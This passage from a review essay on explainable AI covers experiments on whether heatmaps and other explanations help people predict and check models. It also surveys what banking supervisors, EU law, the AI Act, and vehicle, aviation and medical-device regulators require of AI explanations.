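In these experiments, people judge individual pieces of advice. Explanations might also teach people how a model behaves in general, so they can foresee its mistakes. Researchers test this with forward simulation, in which people try to predict the model's output.

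Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, ran such tests online with 1,150 people. Participants first studied pictures together with a classifier's outputs and, in most groups, attribution maps. They then predicted its outputs for new pictures without maps, so that an explanation couldn't give the answer away. One group studied maps that highlighted visually striking areas and had nothing to do with the classifier, to test whether any map would help.

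The researchers used three tasks. In one, the classifier told wolves from huskies by the background, much like Ribeiro and Singh's classifier. In another, it sorted leaves that untrained people find hard to tell apart. The third used everyday photographs from ImageNet, and the classifier had misclassified half of them. The table shows the percentage of correct predictions in the last of three sessions, where guessing would give about 50%.

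| Task | No map | Unrelated map | GradCAM | SmoothGrad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huskies and wolves | 62.9 | 61.4 | 84.1 | 78.0 |
| Leaves | 78.6 | 80.2 | 82.4 | 86.3 |
| ImageNet | 58.8 | 48.5 | 54.1 | 61.4 |

Maps helped a great deal when the classifier relied on the background, and somewhat when it classified leaves. On ImageNet, with the three sessions combined, none of the six methods did better than no map. A map can show that a classifier relies on snow, and "snow means wolf" is an easy rule to learn. If the classifier relies on the dog and still gets the breed wrong, the map shows which part of the image it used but not what it detected there. *Sparks of Explainability* (Fel, 2024), a doctoral thesis that builds on this work, therefore proposes explanations based on concepts.

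Colin and colleagues also found that the usual faithfulness scores did not predict which methods helped people. But the methods also differed in appearance and complexity, which could have hidden an effect of faithfulness. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, avoided this problem by making explanations that differed only in correctness.

Researchers showed 200 people wavy lines and told them that an AI sorted these into two classes. There was no AI. Each line was random apart from one short stretch, which contained either a peak or a dip, and whether it was a peak or a dip decided the class. A heatmap highlighted this stretch. For some participants, the researchers moved the heatmap sideways so that it covered only 85%, 70% or 55% of the right stretch. Everyone practised on 20 lines with feedback and then predicted the class of 20 more without it.

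| Overlap between heatmap and true stretch | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% |
| 85% | 62.5% |
| 70% | 54.4% |
| 55% | 52.5% |

Correctness clearly mattered, since people with the two worst kinds of heatmap did little better than guessing. But raising the overlap from 55% to 70% did not meaningfully help, and the difference between 85% and 100% was too uncertain to interpret. Making an explanation method slightly more faithful may therefore not help its users at all.

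Even with fully correct explanations, some participants stayed close to guessing, while others predicted almost every class correctly. Only 14 of the 51 could say afterwards that peaks and dips distinguished the classes. The heatmap showed them where to look, but they had to work out for themselves what to look for. Participants' ratings of their own understanding matched their results only when the explanations were fully correct. A user's confidence is therefore least informative when the explanation is poor, and in ordinary use nobody knows how correct an explanation is.

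By design, these participants had no specialist knowledge to draw on. A radiologist who sees a heatmap can often guess what the model found there, but may guess wrongly and fill in a medical reason that the model never used.

### Why people want explanations that don't help them decide

The interviews and the experiments partly concern different benefits of explanations. The bank representatives wanted to give customers a reason, and the physicians wanted to know what they could treat. An explanation can serve these purposes without helping anyone spot a wrong prediction. The experiments therefore undermine the claim that explanations make decisions safer, but they do not show that specialists are mistaken to want them.

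Another cause is that specialists judge explanations by how clear they seem. Ud Din and colleagues describe a study of 27 ophthalmologists who often believed they understood an AI's output better than they did. In *Optimal presentation of decision explanations* (Chu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), 22 general practitioners diagnosed lung conditions with an AI whose output was explained through highlighted text, a table, a decision tree or a flowchart. The doctors trusted and preferred the highlighted text most and found the decision tree least tiring, but the format had no significant effect on their accuracy. Their accuracy averaged above 95%, which left little room for improvement. Even so, a hospital could not have learned from these doctors' preferences whether a format improved their diagnoses.

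An explanation exposes an error only to someone who can tell that the reasons are bad. Suppose a model diagnoses pneumonia and highlights a patch of the lung. A radiologist who knows that the patch is an old scar can reject the diagnosis, but a general practitioner who cannot read the patch can't use the highlight to check it. In the experiment by Palod and colleagues, participants who said they already knew the answer to a problem judged the AI correctly 80% of the time without any explanation. Explanations helped those who said they could not solve the problem only slightly, raising their accuracy from 46.7% to between 51% and 59%. These subgroups were small, but Jackson and colleagues report a similar pattern among clinicians. In one study, explanations of the AI's low-confidence advice helped experts but not other clinicians.

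Researchers can test whether people use the content of an explanation or just feel reassured by its presence. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* shuffled the reasons its model gave for insulin doses, so that each factor appeared with the wrong contribution, and showed these faulty explanations to clinicians in ten cases without warning them. If clinicians benefit as much from faulty explanations as from real ones, the benefit cannot come from understanding the model. Few of the trials described here include this check, although Colin and colleagues did something similar with their unrelated maps.

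### Designs that have improved reliance

Only two of the six imaging studies that explicitly tested safety had positive results, and the researchers had designed both systems to make clinicians weigh the advice. In one, ten clinicians saw evidence for and against a diagnosis. Their diagnoses became more accurate, and their trust matched the quality of the advice better than when they saw a single prediction. In the other, 16 clinicians saw similar past cases instead of a heatmap, and accuracy rose from 78.8% to 80.9%, with specialists benefiting most.

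Ud Din and colleagues think such methods work because they make clinicians compare alternatives instead of just looking at a highlighted area. The language-model experiment fits this account, since participants accepted wrong answers less often when they saw two-sided arguments. *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals’ comprehension*, a study of ordinary people reading radiology reports, fits it too. On some tasks where both the person and the AI had been wrong, people moved to the right answer after seeing the AI's explanation, apparently because it made them reconsider their own reasoning. But all of this evidence is thin. The two imaging studies had 26 clinicians in total, and an accuracy gain of two points could disappear in a larger trial.

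The best-designed study of examples is larger, with 118 participants, but they were not medical experts. They understood, trusted and liked counterfactuals (altered scans that would change the AI's answer) more than LIME or another kind of heatmap, though the extra trust is a benefit only if the AI's advice is reliable.

Explanations in medical terms also look promising. In one of three small studies of prostate scans, radiologists gained nothing measurable from attribution maps. In another, they rated the maps poorly and complained that they marked the wrong places. In the third, seven radiologists used an interactive system that explained its findings through clinical concepts, and scored the scans more accurately. The systems differed in other ways too, so the concepts may not be the only reason.

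Showing the model's uncertainty, which the Danish psychologists liked, has had mixed results. Jackson and colleagues describe a study in which clinicians diagnosed more accurately when they saw the AI's level of certainty, but less accurately when that level was high. A confidence figure helps only if it is lower when the model is wrong, and a high figure on a wrong answer can do harm.

Training may help people use any of these designs. Strong and colleagues report that in studies that trained clinicians to use the tools, and to read explanations and displays of uncertainty, clinicians made better diagnoses and relied on the tools more appropriately, particularly if they were novices. People may learn little from experience alone. Choudhury and colleagues told their participants after every case whether the recommendation had been right, and awarded or deducted points. Over 21 cases, average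 trust fell by only about half a point on the seven-point scale, although more than half of the recommendations were wrong. None of the imaging studies followed clinicians long enough to find out whether they eventually learn which of a model's predictions to doubt.

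## What regulators, courts and safety standards require

A model may need an authority's approval as well as its users' trust. For the most part, authorities require neither readable models nor explanations of opaque ones. This suggests they haven't accepted the argument for requiring explanations before approval, which is that tests cover only some of the situations a model will meet.

### Banks and insurers

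American supervisors have published guidance on credit-scoring models since at least 1997. On 17 April 2026 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, withdrew that guidance and the 2011 general guidance on models, known as SR 11-7. It announced this in *Model Risk Management* (2026). The OCC and two other agencies jointly issued the replacement, the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, or SR 26-2.

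Under SR 26-2, a bank should compare a model's outputs with what later happened. If a model gives each of 2,000 loans a 5% risk of default, about 100 should default, and chance alone would seldom change that number by more than 20. If 170 default, the bank has reason to adjust or rebuild the model, whether or not anyone can explain its predictions.

The bank should also assess whether the model's design makes sense, and this is the only place where the agencies mention interpretability. They say that examining the underlying theory may be important for some models, but that "interpretability measures or benchmarking to other models" may be more practical for others. A bank could therefore compare a new boosted-tree model with an established logistic regression without ever explaining a prediction. That comparison is least informative where the two models disagree, which is where the bank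 wanted a new model.

Readable models have an indirect advantage because the agencies count complexity as a source of risk. The agencies also want independent experts to criticise each model and have the standing to get it changed, and experts can more easily criticise a design they can read. When a bank buys a model, the seller may withhold the code, data and method, but the agencies still advise the bank to learn how the model was designed and to keep checking its results.

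The guidance is not binding. The agencies will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, although they can still act if poor management of models leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law. They wrote it mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and they left out generative and agentic AI, the hardest models to interpret, as too new and fast-changing. A bank that used a large language model to assess loans would therefore have to rely on its own general risk controls. The OCC says the agencies plan to ask for information about how banks use generative and agentic AI.

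Canada's supervisor of banks and insurers, OSFI, pays more attention to explanations. Its *Guideline E-23* takes effect on 1 May 2027 and covers AI models without the American exception. OSFI added material on explainability after stakeholders asked for more guidance. Under the guideline, a company should decide how explainable a model must be based on its purpose, its autonomy, the law and its possible effects on customers. Independent reviewers should then judge whether the model meets that standard.

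Even so, a Canadian bank can use an opaque model. OSFI refers to "alternative controls" for black boxes, and a company may approve a model with known weaknesses if it compensates for them or can justify the use. According to Mondaq, the guideline does not prohibit any particular modelling approach. It sets out expectations and specifies no penalties, though a company facing inspection by its supervisor has good reason to meet them.

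### A refused phone contract

European data-protection law gives a refused customer a right to an explanation, which neither supervisor's guidance does. In Austria, a mobile phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the firm Dun & Bradstreet had rated her credit as too poor. The dispute reached the Court of Justice of the European Union, which ruled on 27 February 2025 and summarised its decision in *Automated credit assessment* (2025).

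The full judgment, available on the legal database BAILII, shows that the customer learned little. Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain social and demographic facts equal weight. It also disclosed a score that indicated very good credit, even though the actual assessment had led to her being refused.

A court in Vienna asked an expert what the firm should disclose to the woman it had scored. The expert listed her data, the formula, the value she had received for each factor, and the ranges of data that receive the same value. The firm would also have to list the scores it had produced by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check this information.

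The Court of Justice did not adopt this list, but held that a company must explain the procedure and principles "actually applied" to the person's data, in a concise and intelligible form. Neither a complex formula nor a description of every step in the calculation meets this requirement. The complexity of the calculation does not excuse the company from explaining it. For a credit score, the national court could accept a statement of how far different data would have changed the result, which amounts to a counterfactual explanation.

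The ruling therefore requires an explanation but not a transparent model. A company with a readable model could still break the law by handing over only a long formula. A short points table might pass, since a customer can follow it without help. The words "actually applied" also mean that the explanation has to be faithful, not just plausible.

The customer will find it hard to check whether it is. Freiesleben and colleagues proved that a counterfactual can be true and still not reveal whether refusing her was a mistake. The Court gave her a separate way to see the information the company holds about her, so she can at least correct any errors in it.

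If a company says that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must show the material to the data-protection authority or a court, which decides how much the customer may see. Austria had a law that generally denied access in such cases, and the Court ruled that EU law does not allow this. Having an authority or court review the material deals well with secrecy, but it does little to help customers understand a complex model.

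The Court's interpretation binds other national courts that face the same question. The right applies when a company makes a decision solely by automated means and the decision significantly affects someone.

### The AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 requires makers of high-risk AI systems to design them to be "sufficiently transparent" for the organisations using them to interpret the output and use it appropriately (European Commission, *Article 13*, consolidated text).

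"Transparent" has a looser meaning here than in machine learning, so a maker could probably comply by supplying good instructions with an opaque model. The instructions must state the system's purpose, its tested accuracy and the known circumstances that could create risks. They must also describe the system's ability to provide information that explains its output, but only "where applicable", so the maker of a system without that ability can argue that this requirement does not apply.

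A court might read the duty more strictly because of the EU AI Act's preamble. *Recital 72* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) names opacity and complexity as the concern and says that users should be able to understand how a high-risk system works.

The Act also gives people affected by a decision the right to ask the organisation that made it to explain the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision (*Article 86*, artificialintelligenceact.eu). The right applies when the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and the person considers that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. It covers most of the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include assessing people's creditworthiness but not detecting fraud.

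A commentary from the research programme AlgoSoc argues that the Article 86 right may have little practical effect, because it applies only where no other EU law provides an equivalent right, and data-protection law already does. Article 86 could still help when a loan officer reads a model's output and then makes the final decision, since the data-protection right in the Austrian case concerned fully automated decisions.

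Most of these duties are not yet in force. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the rules for high-risk systems in July 2026 because technical standards were late. The rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026, but it depends on a classification that does not apply until December 2027, so it is unclear whether anyone can use the right before then.

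Many systems will be exempt for longer. According to the amended text in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, the rules cover a system already in use when they begin to apply only if its design later changes significantly. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A private lender could therefore keep an old opaque model for years without meeting Article 13, although it would still have to give refused applicants an explanation under data-protection law.

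### One credit model before an examiner and an applicant

Suppose a large bank lends in both Ohio and Vienna, using a single boosted-tree model with 40 inputs to estimate each applicant's risk of default. The bank automatically refuses anyone whose estimated risk is above 8%. An applicant in Vienna gets an estimate of 11%.

The American examiner wants to know whether the bank can rely on the model across its whole loan book. The bank could show a statement of the model's purpose, its reasons for choosing the data, and a review by people who did not build the model. It could also show a comparison of predicted and actual defaults on recent loans, a benchmark against its old logistic regression, and a plan for monitoring. This evidence could satisfy the examiner without an explanation of any single decision. No such explanation would satisfy the examiner if 170 loans had defaulted where the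 model predicted 100.

That file is no use to the applicant, who needs to know which facts about her the bank used and how they led to the refusal. The bank could tell her that the model estimates the risk of default from her income, employment, debts and payment history, and that she is using 90% of her credit limit. It could then run the model again with 50% instead. If the estimated risk falls to 7.7%, the bank can truthfully say it would have approved the loan at that level of credit use.

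The bank has tested this statement on the model itself, so it accurately describes the behavior it covers. Basing the same advice on SHAP scores would be riskier, because lowering an input with a high score does not always lower the model's output. The applicant may also reply that the 90% is wrong because the record includes a card she cancelled. She can ask for a correction and a new decision. The examiner would not see an error like that in the totals.

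The bank could satisfy refused applicants by giving each a true counterfactual, yet leave the examiner with a serious complaint because its model badly underestimates defaults. It could also pass the examination with a well-calibrated model and give applicants nothing they can understand. An additive model would make it easier to satisfy both, because the examiner could inspect its curves and the applicant could see what each fact contributed to the decision. But neither the American guidance nor the European ruling requires such a model.

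### Evidence about causes in road vehicles

Safety engineers face the hardest form of the accreditation problem because a car will meet conditions that nobody tested. *Output Type Before Quality* (Priyadershi, Pitale and colleagues, 2026) examines what kinds of explanation four documents call for. Three come from the standards body ISO: ISO 26262 on faults in vehicle systems, ISO 21448 on hazards that arise without a fault, and ISO/PAS 8800 on AI in road vehicles. The fourth, AMLAS, is guidance from the University of York on machine learning in autonomous systems.

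The researchers derived 19 criteria and sorted them into seven stages of a system's life, from identifying hazards to investigating incidents. One criterion is a directed chain from a cause, such as glare on a camera, through an error in the AI to dangerous behaviour by the car. They then asked whether each of six explanation methods could produce the required type of evidence at all. A method scored 2 for a criterion it satisfied, 1 for partial success and 0 for failure. For each stage they calculated

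gap = (best score of a causal method − best score of any other method) / (2 × number of criteria).

The causal methods included structural causal models, which represent causes and effects as a diagram of arrows with estimated strengths. On the four criteria for hazard identification, a structural causal model scored the full 8 points and the best other method, counterfactuals, scored 3, a gap of 62.5% of the available points. The gap was 50% for both data management and incident investigation. Causal methods had no advantage at the other four stages. SHAP did poorly on hazard identification because it ranks inputs but doesn't show the chain of causes leading to a hazard.

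This is the closest any of the documents comes to requiring explanations, but the result depends on how the researchers interpreted them. The standards describe what a manufacturer must establish and leave the method open. Priyadershi and colleagues took "causal" evidence to mean evidence of what would happen if someone changed the cause, and they accept that other readings would favour causal methods less. The researchers, who all work for the chipmaker NVIDIA, also scored the methods themselves, and they plan to have outside raters repeat the scoring.

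A method can also supply the right type of evidence but get the content wrong. The researchers tested three of the methods on a driving model, using 1,996 real clips that they altered in seven ways, such as by adding fog, rain or brightness. In one case the car's path was off by 32 metres after a change in brightness, but SHAP ranked brightness eighth among the possible causes. The structural causal model, under its main statistical setting, linked only three of the seven alterations to errors in the car's path. When the researchers tried to work out from later signals which alteration had caused a failure, they were right 30.4% of the time, compared with 30.8% for always guessing the most common alteration.

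Comparing clean clips with altered ones revealed an effect for all seven. This comparison was an experiment, because someone had altered the clips on purpose, although Priyadershi and colleagues call it correlational. It gave direct evidence of causes without any explanation method. Manufacturers can run such experiments before approval, when they can choose what to alter. After a crash, investigators have to work back from the failure to an unknown cause, so they need an explanation more than manufacturers do.

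ISO standards are voluntary unless a law, contract or approval scheme adopts them. When that happens, a manufacturer needs evidence about causes, which it may obtain by experiment.

### Checking every case in aviation

The European aviation regulator, EASA, has published initial guidance on certifying AI. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) describes the guidance's main technical demands. An applicant must set a measurable limit on how much worse a model may perform outside its training data, verify the model against a formal specification, and show that it stays stable throughout its operating conditions, including rare ones. Tests on a sample of cases are not enough. EASA thus accepts the premise of the accreditation argument, but much of what it asks for is mathematical assurance.

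Christensen and colleagues offer one way to provide it for systems that warn pilots of a collision. A table lists the correct advice for every combination of positions and speeds. Even a version cut down about 180-fold takes more than 2 gigabytes, while a recent flight computer has 512 megabytes of memory. A neural network can approximate the table in far less space, but some of its outputs are wrong.

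Their solution, called a safety net, runs the network on every entry in the table and stores each mistake in a small list with the correct answer. In flight, the computer checks the list first and uses the network only if the situation isn't on it. The best networks gave the right advice for at least 97% of entries, and the list corrected the rest. For horizontal manoeuvres, the combined system was almost a thousand times smaller than the table.

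The system matches every entry in the table, although nobody knows how the network works. Every case in the table has been tested, so an examiner doesn't have to infer the system's behaviour in any of them. But the guarantee does not automatically extend to positions between the entries, and the researchers used simplified systems whose tables are up to 10,000 times smaller than the real ones. The approach also requires a complete list of correct answers, which does not exist for brain scans or loan applications.

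EASA has separate objectives for explainability, and an exhaustive check does not meet them by itself. The AI Act may add to these objectives, because the European Union must now take the Act's requirements for high-risk systems into account when it writes detailed aviation rules.

### Medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) usually clears a new medical device if the manufacturer shows that it is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. For a new kind of device, the manufacturer must give reasonable assurance that it is safe and effective. Both standards concern the device's performance and risks, and a manufacturer can meet them with an opaque model.

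In April 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, which uses neural networks to look for diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. Its output is a recommendation either to refer the patient to a specialist or to test again in a year, and no specialist has to interpret the picture. The main evidence was a trial with 900 patients, in which it detected about 87% of cases that needed referral and correctly cleared about 90% of the other patients. The FDA authorised it only for adults with diabetes who had not already been diagnosed with the eye disease. This is close to London's proposal that authorities approve a model for the tasks on which it has passed tests.

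This authorisation shows that a model can pass FDA review without anyone being able to follow its calculations, though one case doesn't establish what the FDA would want from every device. In Europe, Article 13 of the AI Act will apply to high-risk AI in medical devices from August 2028. The European Commission can limit duties under the Act where product law already gives equal protection, so the final requirements for medical AI may differ from the general ones.

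### Assurance cases

An assurance case, or safety case, is a documented argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Engineers have long written them for aircraft, railways and nuclear plants. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual structure, in which an argument connects each claim to the evidence for it.

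For example, a hospital might claim that its X-ray network does not rely on the text printed in the corner of an image. As evidence, it could erase the text from 5,000 images and count how many diagnoses change. In its argument, the hospital would have to explain why those images represent the ones it will see. A heatmap that highlighted the lungs would be weaker evidence, because such maps can look right even when the network is using something else.

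Lee and colleagues list seven kinds of evidence for AI systems: test results, comparisons, expert judgment, formal proofs, records from real use, evidence from models of the system, and evidence about a model's internal mechanism. An explanation can therefore support an assurance case, but a developer can also build a case without one.

In a traditional safety case, an engineer argued that an aircraft's controls were safe by dividing that claim into claims about parts whose behaviour was well understood. Nobody can do this for a large neural network, so developers now argue mostly from tests, or from a comparison with the people or software that the model would replace. Opacity has mainly changed how developers argue for approval, and has less often prevented it.

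If a hospital builds a product on another company's language model, the company may update the model without notice. The tests in the hospital's assurance case would then describe only the old version, and an understanding of that version might not apply to the new one either. The hospital would have to repeat the tests or insist on a version that stays fixed.

### Whether approval depends on explanations

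| Rule or guidance | Explanation required | Force |
|---|---|---|
| US bank guidance | Optional, with benchmarking as an alternative | Not enforceable |
| Canadian guideline | Depends on the use, with other controls possible | Supervisor's expectations from May 2027 |
| EU data-protection law | Yes, to the affected person | Binding now |
| AI Act, Article 13 | Enough for users to interpret the output | Binding from December 2027 or August 2028 |
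| AI Act, Article 86 | Yes, to the affected person | Binding, but unclear before December 2027 |
| Road-vehicle standards | Evidence about causes, by any suitable method | Voluntary unless adopted |
| European aviation guidance | Some, in addition to verification | Initial guidance for future certification |

In practice, accreditation depends mainly on documentation and evidence of performance. None of these authorities requires a transparent model, and when supervisors mention explanations of opaque models, they usually allow an alternative. The strongest legal duty to explain arises once a model is in use, and companies owe it to the people its decisions affect.

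Authorities may be asking for too little. A trial like the one for IDx-DR would not reveal a pattern like the asthma rule, because that rule held for every patient treated in the usual way. To catch such patterns, an authority could require experiments on the model, like those the vehicle researchers performed, or an exhaustive check where the task allows one. It would need to require an explanation only if nobody could say in advance what to test.
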